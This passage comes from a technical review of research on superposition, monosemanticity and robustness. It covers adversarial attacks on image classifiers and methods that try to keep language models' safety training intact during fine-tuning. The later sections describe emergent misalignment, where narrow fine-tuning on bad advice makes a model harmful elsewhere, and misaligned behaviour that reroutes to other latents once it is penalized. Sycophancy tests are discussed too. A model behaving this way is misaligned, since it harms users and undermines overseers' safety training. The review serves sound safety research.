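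However, the correlation describes the form attacks take, not how easily they succeed. From the narrowest layer to the widest, the average overlap falls by four-fifths, but accuracy under attack rises only from 11.5% to 13.8%. As a share of the images each network classifies correctly without an attack, it falls from 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues note that accuracy on corrupted images follows clean accuracy while accuracy under attack does not, and conclude that a general loss of capacity does not cause the vulnerability. By the same reasoning, overlap between the class directions isn't the main cause either. A weaker attack might have revealed some benefit from the wider layers, and interference in earlier layers, which they did not measure, could also matter.

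They conclude only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input, and in a large network that may be something other than superposition.

### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

Adversarial training adds attacked inputs, with their correct answers, to the training data. If superposition makes networks vulnerable, adversarial training should push them to use less of it. Elhage and colleagues found that it did in their toy networks, but removing superposition completely required training on attacks 80% as large as the input.

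Gorton and Lewis trained toy networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks were less vulnerable to attack and had fewer concepts per dimension than normally trained ones. The average interference between different concepts was about twice as high in the normally trained networks, a difference they illustrate with one network of each kind. The adversarially trained networks also withstood attacks better than expected from their level of superposition, so the training must have changed something else, perhaps which concepts overlap.

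For real images, they compared ResNet18 classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths. Superposition can't be measured directly in such networks, so they trained SAEs on the activations and used the rebuilding error as a proxy. With the same number of active latents, the error was lower for more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other explanation. One possibility is that a robust network's activations vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to rebuild whether or not concepts overlap. (The paper also gives the layers between 256 and 2,048 dimensions, which are the sizes in ResNet50, so anyone repeating the experiment should check which network it used.)

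Attacked images also activated more latents. In the last group of layers, the average rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under an attack that takes a single gradient step. The increase under PGD would follow if attacks work by slightly activating many overlapping concepts. It could also occur if an SAE trained on ordinary images needs more latents to describe any unfamiliar activation.

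A larger set of experiments gave mixed results. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate how many concepts a layer effectively represents from how evenly its activity is spread over SAE latents. If pᵢ is latent i's share of the total activity, the number of effective concepts is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equally active latents give F = 4. If one accounts for 70% of the activity and the others for 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition.

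Adversarial training as much as doubled the number of effective concepts on two-class tasks but cut it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wider networks tended to gain effective concepts and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers but grew up to fourfold in the late ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds concepts that help it resist attacks, while one without it has to drop some.

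These results contradict the idea that adversarial training always reduces this measure of superposition. Their implications for interference are less clear, because a layer with unused dimensions can represent more concepts without making them overlap. The results may also be compatible with Gorton and Lewis's results for ResNet18, because a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes may have no capacity to spare.

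### The rival account: fragile features of the data

Superposition is a property of how a network stores concepts. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trace adversarial examples to the data instead. They argue that images contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the class well but that people cannot make sense of and a tiny change can alter. Training a network only for accuracy encourages it to use these features.

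Their best-known experiment trains a new network only on attacked images. For example, they slightly alter a photograph of a dog so that an existing network classifies it as a cat, then label it "cat". To a person, every image in the resulting dataset looks mislabelled. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts that a network trained on such images still classifies ordinary photographs well. The small alterations must therefore contain something that real cats have too. In another experiment, removing non-robust features from the training images made networks less vulnerable but also less accurate on natural images.

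If this account is right, a network without superposition could still be easy to attack. For example, a unit might respond only to a faint texture found in most photographs of cats. It would be monosemantic and overlap with no other unit, but an attacker could add the texture to a photograph of a dog without anyone noticing. Stevinson and colleagues' toy task rules this out by design, because changing the evidence enough to change which sum is largest also changes the true class.

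Gorton and Lewis defend the superposition account against the experiment with attacked images by suggesting that attacks combine interfering patterns that are themselves useful, so a new network can learn from them. The formula for the best attack partly supports this. In the three-class example, the attack lowers the evidence for class 3 but also raises the evidence for class 2, and a new network could learn from that increase. The experiment shows that attacks contain useful information about the target class, but it doesn't rule out that they contain other things too.

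Both accounts may be partly right. Stevinson and colleagues say their account complements explanations based on the data, and argue that whether a feature is fragile depends partly on how the network represents it. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use predictive features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network's weights.

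Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to combine the accounts in a toy model with 100 concepts and 20 dimensions. Thirty strong concepts, with values multiplied by 6, represent robust features, and 70 weak concepts, with values multiplied by 0.2, represent non-robust ones. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak concepts at all four levels of sparsity tested. Ordinary training dropped none at the two sparsest levels. On this view, adversarial training reduces superposition because the network drops non-robust concepts and has fewer left to store.

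The result depends heavily on the strengths chosen for the concepts. Attacks were limited to 10% of the average length of an input, and the strong concepts account for nearly all of that length. By a rough calculation from the published settings, the attacks were five to eight times as large as a weak concept's typical value, so they could erase or create one. Dropping the weak concepts also adds little to the total error, since their squared errors are about 900 times smaller than those of strong ones. Fragile patterns in real images may be much more useful for the task than these weak concepts are.

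### Monosemantic units without less interference

Even if reducing superposition made real networks robust, making their units monosemantic might not. The 45-degree rotation described earlier makes two monosemantic neurons polysemantic but leaves the directions of their concepts perpendicular. If the weights in later layers are rotated to match, the network gives the same output as before for every input, so it is exactly as easy to attack.

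Training with dropout can make neurons less monosemantic while also reducing superposition. Bereska and colleagues cite earlier work in which dropout made neurons more polysemantic, because the network spread each concept over several neurons in case some were switched off. In their own tests, dropout reduced the number of effective concepts by up to half.

An SAE can provide more monosemantic units without reducing the overlap between the network's own concepts. Stevinson and colleagues inserted SAEs into CLIP's image encoder, one layer at a time, so that later layers received the reconstructed activations. Each SAE had 49,152 latents for 768-dimensional activations. They used images that CLIP classified correctly before an attack and incorrectly after it. With an SAE in layer 2, 5 or 8, CLIP classified only 1% or 2% of the attacked images correctly. With an SAE in layer 11, it classified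 11% correctly, but its accuracy on the unaltered images fell from 100% to 86%.

The attacks were designed without considering the SAE, so an attacker who knew about it could probably do even better. The test was meant to check that SAEs preserve an attack's effect so that researchers can study it, not to find a defence. It also provides little evidence about networks trained to have monosemantic units from the start. Zhang and colleagues tested such features with random noise, which doesn't search for the most damaging direction. The finding that more class-selective networks resist attacks better is encouraging, but class selectivity is not the same as monosemanticity.

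Bereska and colleagues propose a more direct experiment, limiting superposition through the network's design and then measuring the network's robustness. Researchers could test NCL similarly by running PGD against ordinary and non-negative networks of equal clean accuracy. They would also need to measure how much concepts overlap in each network, to tell whether any gain in robustness came from less interference or from units with single meanings.

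## Does encouraging monosemanticity help when language models are fine-tuned?

Fine-tuning can damage what a language model learned earlier, including its training to avoid harmful answers. Two groups have tried to limit such damage or overfitting with constraints meant to encourage monosemantic units. Yan and colleagues added a decorrelation penalty to training on human preferences. Their method outscored the standard one in all nine comparisons, but the tests were small. Zhang and colleagues used a sparse update, which lowered one harm score greatly on one task but barely on another. Neither group checked whether individual units had come to respond to single concepts.

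### Preference training and decorrelation

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For a prompt x with preferred answer a and rejected answer b, the loss is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) and

m = β log [π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] − β log [π(b|x) / π₀(b|x)]

Here π is the probability of an answer under the model being trained, π₀ is its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and β is a constant. The reward margin, m, grows when the preferred answer becomes more likely than it was at the start, or the rejected answer becomes less likely.

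Increasing m always lowers the loss further. At the start m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss only to 0.63. Lowering it to 0.01 requires multiplying the ratio of the two probabilities by about 10²⁰. Yan and colleagues argue that with few training pairs, a model achieves such large margins by relying on shortcuts, patterns that happen to distinguish the preferred answers from the rejected ones but have little to do with why people preferred them.

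They also found that DPO by itself raises decorrelation in Llama-2-7B, meaning that the activations for different texts become less alike. They conclude that monosemanticity is a desirable result of preference training and should be encouraged. This would not follow even if decorrelation measured monosemanticity, because a property that changes while a model improves may not have caused the improvement. They also compared the model only before and after DPO. Measuring decorrelation after supervised fine-tuning on the same data would show whether the rise has anything to do with preferences.

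### Adding a penalty to DPO

Yan and colleagues' method, Decorrelated Policy Optimization (DecPO), adds a term to the DPO loss:

0.0001 × ‖zzᵀ − I‖²

The matrix z holds activations from one block of the model (Llama-2-7B has 32), scaled so that each row has length 1. The penalty is zero when all the rows are perpendicular to each other.

The strength of this term depends on whether the rows are texts or neurons, which is unclear from the paper. For eight texts whose activations all have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the term is 0.0045, which is tiny compared with a DPO loss of 0.69. If the rows are the 11,008 neurons in a block of Llama-2-7B, a similarity of only 0.1 between them gives about 121, which would dominate training. Anyone repeating the experiment needs to check the code to see which the rows are.

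During training on toxic and non-toxic texts, decorrelation rose quickly with both DPO and DecPO and then fell. Yan and colleagues interpret the fall as overfitting. Because decorrelation fell less with DecPO, especially late in training, they conclude that DecPO's penalty slows overfitting by making the model learn more varied features. But the penalty directly encourages decorrelation, so decorrelation should stay higher with DecPO even if the model overfits just as much.

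Their results for the reward margin only partly fit the explanation. DecPO produced larger margins than DPO throughout training, on both the training pairs and held-out pairs. The larger margin on held-out pairs is a real improvement. But if DPO overfits by driving the training margin too high, a penalty that prevents this should lower the training margin, and DecPO raised it. In the ImageNet-100 experiment with few labels, by contrast, non-negative fine-tuning fitted the training images worse and new images better, as one expects of a regularizer.

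### Results of DecPO

Yan and colleagues tested three models on three tasks. In the toxicity task, the model continues a text that invites a toxic continuation. In the cognitive reframing task, it offers a positive thought about a situation that someone sees negatively. The sycophancy task tests whether the model avoids telling users what they want to hear. The table gives the percentage of successful outputs. The L1 penalty, a common way to encourage sparsity, penalizes the sum of the activations' sizes, which pushes them towards zero.

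| Model | Task | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | DPO with L1 penalty | DecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Toxicity | 26.0 | 44.0 | 50.0 | 56.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | Reframing | 31.7 | 45.6 | 47.8 | 53.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | Sycophancy | 20.0 | 11.1 | 13.3 | 22.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Toxicity | 24.0 | 30.0 | 28.0 | 43.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Reframing | 67.2 | 69.5 | 62.8 | 75.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Sycophancy | 64.4 | 68.0 | 67.0 | 74.0 |
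| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Toxicity | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Reframing | 72.5 | 78.3 | 83.6 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Sycophancy | 11.1 | 13.3 | 11.1 | 17.8 |

DecPO beat DPO in every comparison, by 6 to 13 points on the two Llama-2 models and by an average of 3.8 points on Llama-3. The L1 penalty scored higher than DecPO on toxicity in Llama-3 (58 against 57), although Yan and colleagues state that it was inferior in every setting. It beat plain DPO in only five of the nine comparisons. Sparsity alone therefore did not reliably help, although a different strength of the L1 penalty might have worked better.

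Some of DecPO's gains over DPO only make up for harm that DPO did. Llama-2-7B scored 20.0% on sycophancy with no fine-tuning and no examples in the prompt. It scored 11.1% with DPO and 22.2% with DecPO, so DecPO doubled DPO's score but beat the original model by only 2.2 percentage points.

The tests also seem to have been small. Yan and colleagues do not give their size, but every toxicity score is a whole percentage, as it would be with 100 prompts. With that many prompts, the difference between 44% and 56% would have a standard error of about 7 points, so it could be due to chance. The sycophancy scores of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3 are all multiples of 1/45. If there were 45 questions, Llama-2-7B answered ten successfully after DecPO, five after DPO and nine without fine-tuning.

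Winning all nine comparisons is harder to explain by luck. If the penalty made no difference and the comparisons were independent, this would happen once in 512 times. But the choice of block could also have inflated the scores by chance. DecPO's scores varied a lot with the block that received the penalty, and the best block was in the middle of the model for toxicity and near the beginning for reframing. Yan and colleagues do not explain how they chose the block for the main results. If the penalty had no effect, the true success rate was 50%, and they tested eight blocks on 100 prompts each, the best of eight independent results would average about 57%. Choosing the block on separate data, then repeating the training with several random seeds, would remove this doubt.

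### What the judge counted as success

GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, judged whether each output was successful. In the toxicity test, a response succeeded only if it continued the text without being toxic, so a refusal counted as a failure. The chat models mostly answered toxic prompts with an apology and a refusal, which helps explain why Llama-2-7B-Chat scored lower than Llama-2-7B after the same training.

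DecPO's 13-point gain on the chat model could thus mean that the model wrote less toxic text or that it refused less often. The difference matters for safety, but Yan and colleagues do not report the two separately.

The sycophancy test has a similar weakness. In the training pairs, the preferred answer is always the one that conflicts with the user's profile. If the user campaigns against all animal products, for example, the preferred answer is that people can consume them ethically. A model that contradicted every user would do well on this test without being any more truthful.

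To check that DecPO makes the model easier to interpret, Yan and colleagues looked up which words the most prominent dimensions of its layers promote. In a model trained on the toxicity data, the last layer promoted "killed", "destroyed", "attacked" and similar words, while the first layer promoted meaningless word fragments. But the researchers show these words only for models trained with DecPO. The last layer feeds almost directly into the choice of the next word, so its dimensions may correspond to recognizable words even without the penalty. To show that DecPO made units more monosemantic, the researchers would need to compare the same layers after DPO alone, and examine what activates the units as well as which words they promote.

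### Sparse updates with MonoLoRA

Zhang and colleagues were concerned with a different problem, the loss of safety training during later fine-tuning. Their method modifies LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. If a layer multiplies its input x by the weight matrix W₀, LoRA changes the output to

y = W₀x + ABx

B reduces the input to r numbers, and A expands these to the size of the output. With r = 8, as in this experiment, and a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA trains 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million.

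MonoLoRA adds a ReLU at three points. Zhang and colleagues give the formula in their October 2024 preprint:

y = W₀x + ReLU(A ReLU(B ReLU(x)))

The original part of the layer still works as before. This matters because when Yan and colleagues replaced the activation function throughout a Llama model with a ReLU, the model collapsed.

The three ReLUs make the update sparse, but they also limit what it can do. The outermost one prevents the update from lowering any output. If the original layer gives 3 and the new task calls for 2, LoRA can add −1, while MonoLoRA can at best leave the 3 unchanged. The innermost ReLU discards every negative part of the input. Both limits could keep the fine-tuned model closer to the original, and so preserve its safety training, even if no unit gained a clearer meaning. The ReLUs also make it impossible to add the product AB to W₀ after training, which LoRA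 allows so that the model runs no slower.

LoRA normally starts with A at zero so that the update has no effect at first. In common software, a ReLU passes back no gradient when its input is exactly zero, so MonoLoRA would never start learning from there. Zhang and colleagues must have initialized it differently, but they do not describe how.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 5,000 examples from each of two datasets. SST-2 contains film reviews labelled positive or negative, and Dolly contains instructions with written answers. The model went through the SST-2 examples 20 times and the Dolly examples once. Two other models then scored how harmful its responses to a set of risky prompts were, with lower scores being better. One of them, ShieldGemma, gives a score averaged over dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content. The task score is accuracy for SST-2 and, for Dolly,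 how much the model's answer overlaps with the reference answer.

| Task | Method | Harm, ShieldGemma | Harm, Beavertails judge | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Before fine-tuning | 4.83 | 20.9 | 88.7 |
| SST-2 | LoRA | 7.90 | 20.6 | 92.8 |
| SST-2 | MonoLoRA | 3.53 | 20.0 | 94.8 |
| Dolly | Before fine-tuning | 4.83 | 20.9 | 10.2 |
| Dolly | LoRA | 6.12 | 23.8 | 14.1 |
| Dolly | MonoLoRA | 6.04 | 22.6 | 14.5 |

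The best evidence for MonoLoRA comes from models fine-tuned on SST-2 and scored for harm by ShieldGemma. LoRA raised the harm score by 3.07, mainly through harassment, hate speech and sexual content. MonoLoRA lowered it by 1.30 and was two points more accurate on the task. But after fine-tuning on Dolly, the two methods had almost the same harm score.

The Beavertails judge's scores show nearly the opposite pattern. By these scores, LoRA did no harm on SST-2, so MonoLoRA had no harm to prevent. On Dolly, LoRA raised the score by 2.9, and MonoLoRA prevented 1.2 of that increase. If the scores are percentages of 1,000 responses, a difference of 1.2 has a standard error of about 1.9. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

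MonoLoRA's harm score on SST-2 is also lower than the original chat model's, which is odd for a method meant to preserve what the model had already learned. This may be because the model trained for 20 passes to reply with a single word, "positive" or "negative". If it began to answer risky prompts the same way, its replies would be harmless but useless. Checking the length and helpfulness of the replies would show whether this happened.

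The amount of sparsity also doesn't match the benefit. The share of zero activations averaged about 40% after both tasks, but the gain measured by ShieldGemma was large for one task and practically zero for the other. According to the preprint, these percentages describe activations inside the added module, so they don't show whether Llama's own neurons became sparser, let alone more monosemantic.

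On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the original model and both versions fine-tuned on Dolly each averaged 47%. Zhang and colleagues think this fits their view that monosemanticity helps robustness more than ordinary accuracy. LoRA had not lowered the MMLU score, so the test could not show whether MonoLoRA protects general knowledge.

### Starting from safety-related directions

Later methods use an SAE to choose which directions in a model's activations fine-tuning should use or avoid. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, present SAILS, a method for teaching models to refuse harmful requests. They argue that LoRA does this poorly because polysemanticity mixes safety-related directions with unrelated concepts and because training has to find the right directions from a random start.

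SAILS improves LoRA's starting point by using latents from an SAE. It selects the latents whose average activation differs most between safe and unsafe responses, then reduces their decoder directions to a smaller set of perpendicular directions. These become the starting value of the LoRA matrix that determines which outputs the update can change. During training, an optional penalty discourages activations outside the chosen directions.

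On Gemma-2-9B, SAILS reached a best safety rate of 99.6%, compared with 92.2% for full fine-tuning. It trained only 0.19% of the parameters and matched versions of the models that had gone through much more resource-intensive preference training. The gain over full fine-tuning is large, but the main baselines do not include LoRA initialized from safety-related directions found without an SAE. That comparison would show whether the SAE's latents matter or whether any informed initialization would work as well.

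The researchers also give a proof that monosemantic features make the safety-related directions easier to find. Suppose safety depends on r concepts. One method subtracts the average activations for unsafe responses from those for safe responses and keeps the difference as its only direction. By the theorem, this method has an error of √(r − 1), however much data it uses. The other method selects SAE latents one by one and keeps a direction for each. Its error can be arbitrarily small if the SAE is good enough.

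The proof does not show that polysemanticity causes the error. In an example that is not from the paper, a network has two perfectly monosemantic neurons, both related to safety and each more active by 1 on safe responses. The difference between the average activations is (1, 1), which is one direction, while the two neurons span a plane. The error is √(2 − 1) = 1, as in the theorem, even though neither neuron is polysemantic. The first method fails because it keeps one direction where r are needed. LoRA is not limited to one direction and used 16 in these experiments. The second method's success depends on the assumption that each concept has its own SAE latent with very little crosstalk, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

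### Blocking concepts during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also produce emergent misalignment, in which the model behaves harmfully far outside that task. For example, a model trained to give bad financial advice may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. If the harmful behaviour depends on a few identifiable concepts, one could try to keep fine-tuning from using them.

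Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes chosen directions from the activations while the model trains. If an activation is (3, 4) and the unwanted concept has the direction (1, 0), the later layers receive (0, 4). Training can't reduce the loss by strengthening a signal that never reaches those layers, so the model has to solve the task another way.

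In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) leave the activations intact and penalize certain changes to them. They first look for the SAE latents whose average activation on 44 test prompts differs most between a safe model and one that narrow fine-tuning has made misaligned. They then test whether adding each latent's direction to the safe model's activations causes misaligned answers, and whether subtracting it from the misaligned model's activations reduces such answers. Finally, they rank the latents by the strongest effect each can produce while incoherent answers stay below a fixed limit, such as 10%.

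They then fine-tune the safe model again with a penalty on the selected latents. For a latent that rises with misalignment, the penalty at each token is

ReLU(z − z₀)²

where z is the latent's activation in the model being trained and z₀ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original. If z₀ is 2 and z rises to 5, the penalty is 9. If z falls to 1, there is no penalty. For latents that fall with misalignment, the signs are reversed.

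The main experiments use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and an SAE on its 20th block. The researchers selected latents using the financial advice data and applied the penalty while fine-tuning on six kinds of harmful task, such as bad legal advice and insecure code. Averaged over the six, with two training runs each, misaligned answers to separate test prompts fell by 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and success on the narrow task fell by 4.1% in relative terms. (The abstract describes a reduction of up to 95% with no loss of quality or task performance, which is more favourable than these averages.)

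The test is demanding because the model has to learn to give bad advice on the narrow task without becoming harmful elsewhere. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report that their method gave a consistently better compromise between these aims than several alternatives, including a penalty that keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of the original. They also repeated the procedure on smaller Llama and Qwen models.

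This is stronger evidence for the usefulness of SAE latents than the CLIP experiment with SAE-FT, where a simple penalty without an SAE did almost as well. But like SAE-FT, it does not test whether monosemantic networks are more robust, because the finished model still runs on its own neurons. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also selected latents for their effect on behaviour, and a latent with several meanings could be selected this way.

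With longer training, misaligned behaviour could return despite the penalty, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that the model had shifted it to other latents or layers. Monosemanticity would not prevent this, because several units can share a meaning even when each unit has only one, so the model can still use the units that aren't blocked. Ustaomeroglu and Qu partly restored the protection by modifying the method, and they suggest covering more directions and several layers at once.

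It is also uncertain how far these results extend. Researchers tested DecPO, MonoLoRA, SAILS and BLOCK-EM on open models released in 2023 and 2024, with at most 9 billion parameters. A larger model may have more alternative routes for a blocked concept, so it would be particularly useful to check whether misalignment also returns under long training in current models.

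## Is monosemanticity the cause of the gains?

Methods that make units more monosemantic also change other properties of the features. NCL makes features sparse and non-negative, an SAE makes them sparse and can change their scale, and both may reduce overfitting for reasons unrelated to what the features mean. Any of these changes could explain a rise in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to monosemanticity, but they never vary it while keeping the other properties fixed.

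### What else differs between the features

The three sets of features in their linear-probe experiments compare as follows.

| Property | Ordinary | SAE | NCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Units active for each image | Almost all | 256 | A small share |
| Negative values | Many | Few or none | None |
| Overall scale | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The number of dimensions is the same for all three, so it can't explain the differences in accuracy by itself. But features with 2,048 coordinates may vary mostly along a much smaller number of directions, which leaves a classifier less room to fit wrong labels. For linear regression with an L2 penalty (a penalty on the sum of the squared weights), statisticians measure this room by the effective number of parameters,

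Σ v / (v + λ)

where v is the amount of variation along each direction and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose λ is 1 and there are 100 directions. If the features vary by 1 along each direction, the effective number of parameters is 50. If they vary by 9.1 along ten directions and by 0.1 along the other 90, the total variation is the same, but the effective number is only 17. The second set of features would therefore overfit less, whatever its units respond to.

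The scale of the features can have a similar effect. Each training step changes a probe's weights in proportion to the features, and the probe multiplies those weights by the features again to compute its scores. Halving all the features therefore slows the change in the scores by a factor of four, as dividing the learning rate by four would. A probe that learns more slowly fits fewer wrong labels in a fixed number of passes over the data. With an L2 penalty, halving the features also has the same effect on the fully trained probe as quadrupling the penalty.

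NCL and SAE features could easily differ in scale from ordinary ones. Setting the negative half of a symmetric set of values to zero halves their average square. The scale of SAE latents is arbitrary unless the size of the decoder's weights is fixed, because doubling every latent and halving those weights gives the same reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues trained every probe for 50 passes and report neither its learning rate nor its penalty, so a difference in scale may account for some of the gain.

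The results before the projector make it unlikely that non-negativity alone explains the gains. Sparsity is more plausible, since even an SAE with half its latents active helped when 90% of the labels were wrong. Plain regularization is also more plausible, and it would fit the fine-tuning results too.

### Rotating the features

Rotating the features can remove monosemanticity without changing how similar any two images' features are. The rotation also doesn't change the predictions of a common kind of linear probe.

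1. The probe scores class c as w_c · h, where h is the image's feature vector and w_c holds the weights for that class. All the weights start at zero.
2. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights to w_c − γ Σᵢ (p_ic − y_ic) hᵢ. Here γ is the learning rate, p_ic is the probability the probe gives to class c for training image i, and y_ic is 1 if the image has that label and 0 otherwise. An L2 penalty also shrinks all the weights by the same factor.
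3. The weights are therefore always a weighted sum of the training images' features, Σᵢ a_ic hᵢ, and the score of a new image is Σᵢ a_ic (hᵢ · h).
4. The probabilities in step 2 depend on scores of the same form. The features thus affect training and prediction only through dot products between images.
5. Rotating all the features leaves every dot product unchanged, so the probe makes the same predictions after every training step.
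6. Each unit is now a mixture of the original units, so units that each responded to one concept generally respond to several.

Suppose a two-class probe learns from one image per class, with features (1, 0) and (0, 1). One step with a learning rate of 1 gives the weights (0.5, −0.5), so a new image with features (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.4. After a 45-degree rotation, the training images have features (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), the new image has features (0.57, 0.71), and the same step gives the weights (0.71, 0). The new image still scores 0.4, although both units now respond to both training images.

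*Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves this result for a two-class linear classifier whose weights start at zero, including when training stops early. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues, 2024) explains that it also holds for a neural network trained on top of the features, if the network's first layer is fully connected and its initial weights come from a rotationally symmetric distribution. The predictions then match only on average over random starts. Neither paper discusses monosemanticity, so applying the result to NCL and SAE features is an inference that still needs to be tested experimentally.

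If the probes of Zhang and colleagues meet these conditions, rotating the NCL features would leave the probes' accuracy with 90% wrong labels at 48.1%, while the features' semantic consistency would fall to about 1%. The gain would have to come from the features' geometry (the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them). Rotation also destroys sparsity and non-negativity, so the probe cannot benefit directly from those either.

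The NCL constraint may still be a good way to produce a helpful geometry. NCL pushes unlike images towards separate sets of active units, so a wrong label on one image has little effect on the scores of images unlike it. Monosemantic units would be a by-product of this separation, and the probe would do equally well without them.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) rotated the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a real network: AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained here to recognize types of scene. For each unit, they marked the 0.5% of image positions where it was most active and compared these with regions that people had labelled with concepts such as objects, textures and colours. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the area shared by the two regions was more than 4% of their combined area. Every unit has the same share of marked positions,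 so a unit cannot score well just by firing rarely.

After a random rotation of the representation, the number of distinct concepts that had a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations had smaller effects. The original units were therefore much better aligned with concepts than random directions are. But the later layers can reverse the rotation first, so the network can still give exactly the same answers. Bau and colleagues conclude that interpretability is neither an inevitable result of a representation's ability to tell classes apart nor a requirement for it. They rely on the rotation being reversible and did not retrain a classifier on the rotated units.

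A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), nevertheless reports that a representation's interpretability is relevant to how well it works as a general visual feature. Both findings can be true, because the training conditions that produce useful geometry may also tend to align units with concepts.

### When single units matter

The rotation argument fails for training methods that treat each unit separately. There are several common cases:

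- An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights. The weights (1, 0) cost 1, but after a 45-degree rotation they become (0.71, 0.71) and cost 1.41. The penalty thus favours classifiers that need only a few units.
- Adam and Adagrad, two widely used training algorithms, adjust the step size for each weight according to its past gradients.
- Researchers often divide each feature by its standard deviation before training a probe. This amplifies units that vary little, and a rotation changes which units those are.
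- Fine-tuning may pass the features through a ReLU. The ReLU turns the features (1, −1) into (1, 0) and so loses the second value. A 45-degree rotation first turns them into (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged.
- Some probes use only a few selected units, as those of Kantamneni and colleagues did with SAE latents.

The argument therefore applies to the linear probes on NCL and SAE features only if their training avoided these cases, and it does not cover non-negative fine-tuning or MonoLoRA. Sensitivity to single units also does not guarantee that monosemantic units have an advantage. In the noisy regression problems that Warmuth and colleagues analysed, Adam and Adagrad moved away from solutions that use few features and learned the noise before the signal.

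With a suitable training method, however, monosemantic units could have a real advantage when labels are noisy. Ghosh and colleagues consider a two-class problem with d features, of which only s affect the label. These s features determine the probability of each class, and the training labels are drawn at random from those probabilities. They prove that the expected loss of a learner unaffected by rotation of the features exceeds the best possible value by an amount of order (d − 1)/n, where n is the number of examples. A simple learner that treats features separately can reduce this excess to order (s log d)/n. For 2,048 features, ten of them relevant, and 50,000 examples, the two expressions are 0.041 and 0.0015, although the actual excesses also depend on unknown constants.

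Their learner replaces each weight with a product of two numbers, wᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, and trains both by gradient descent. If u and v are equal, a weight changes at a rate proportional to its size, so it grows faster as it gets larger. Suppose the weights for a relevant feature and an irrelevant one both start at 0.01, with constant gradients of 1 and 0.1. After 2 units of time, the weights are 0.55 and 0.015, a ratio of 37 to 1. Training the weights directly from zero would give 2 and 0.2, a ratio of 10 to 1.

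The advantage depends on noise in the labels. If the learner receives the true probabilities instead of random labels, ordinary training also finds the right weights once there are more examples than features. This result is the closest theoretical support for the idea that monosemantic units protect against wrong labels, closer than the two theorems of Zhang and colleagues. But it requires that each class depend on few units and that the training method make use of this. The SAE probes of Kantamneni and colleagues did so by selecting up to 128 latents, yet on average they did no better than ordinary probes when labels were wrong.

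### Sparsity without any claim about meaning

Experiments on sparse activations show how much robustness can improve without any attempt to give units clear meanings. Li, You and colleagues (2022) found in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* that transformers, the standard design for language models, develop sparse activations on their own during training. In the layers that use a ReLU, an average of only 3.0% of neurons had nonzero outputs for a given input in the language model T5-Base, and 6.3% in the image classifier ViT-B/16.

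This sparsity also appeared when the data had no learnable concepts. Fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active when the researchers trained the image classifier with random labels or replaced the images with random pixels. They suggest that the early steps of training push activations down whatever the data is, and they prove a version of this for a network's initial weights. This is another reason not to treat a high share of zeros as a sign of monosemanticity.

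Li and colleagues then forced the image classifier to be sparser. In each of these layers, which have 3,072 neurons, they kept the 128 largest activations and set the others to zero, during both training and testing. They trained this network and a standard one from scratch on ImageNet, replacing some of the training labels with random ones in two of the tests. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last column shows how much of the standard network's lost accuracy the sparse network recovered.

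| Test | Standard | 128 active neurons | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels and images | 74.9 | 74.8 | |
| 40% of labels replaced | 59.4 | 62.1 | 17% |
| 80% of labels replaced | 25.4 | 30.8 | 11% |
| Gaussian noise in test images | 39.5 | 42.3 | 8% |
| Impulse noise in test images | 37.4 | 40.1 | 7% |
| Shot noise in test images | 38.6 | 40.7 | 6% |

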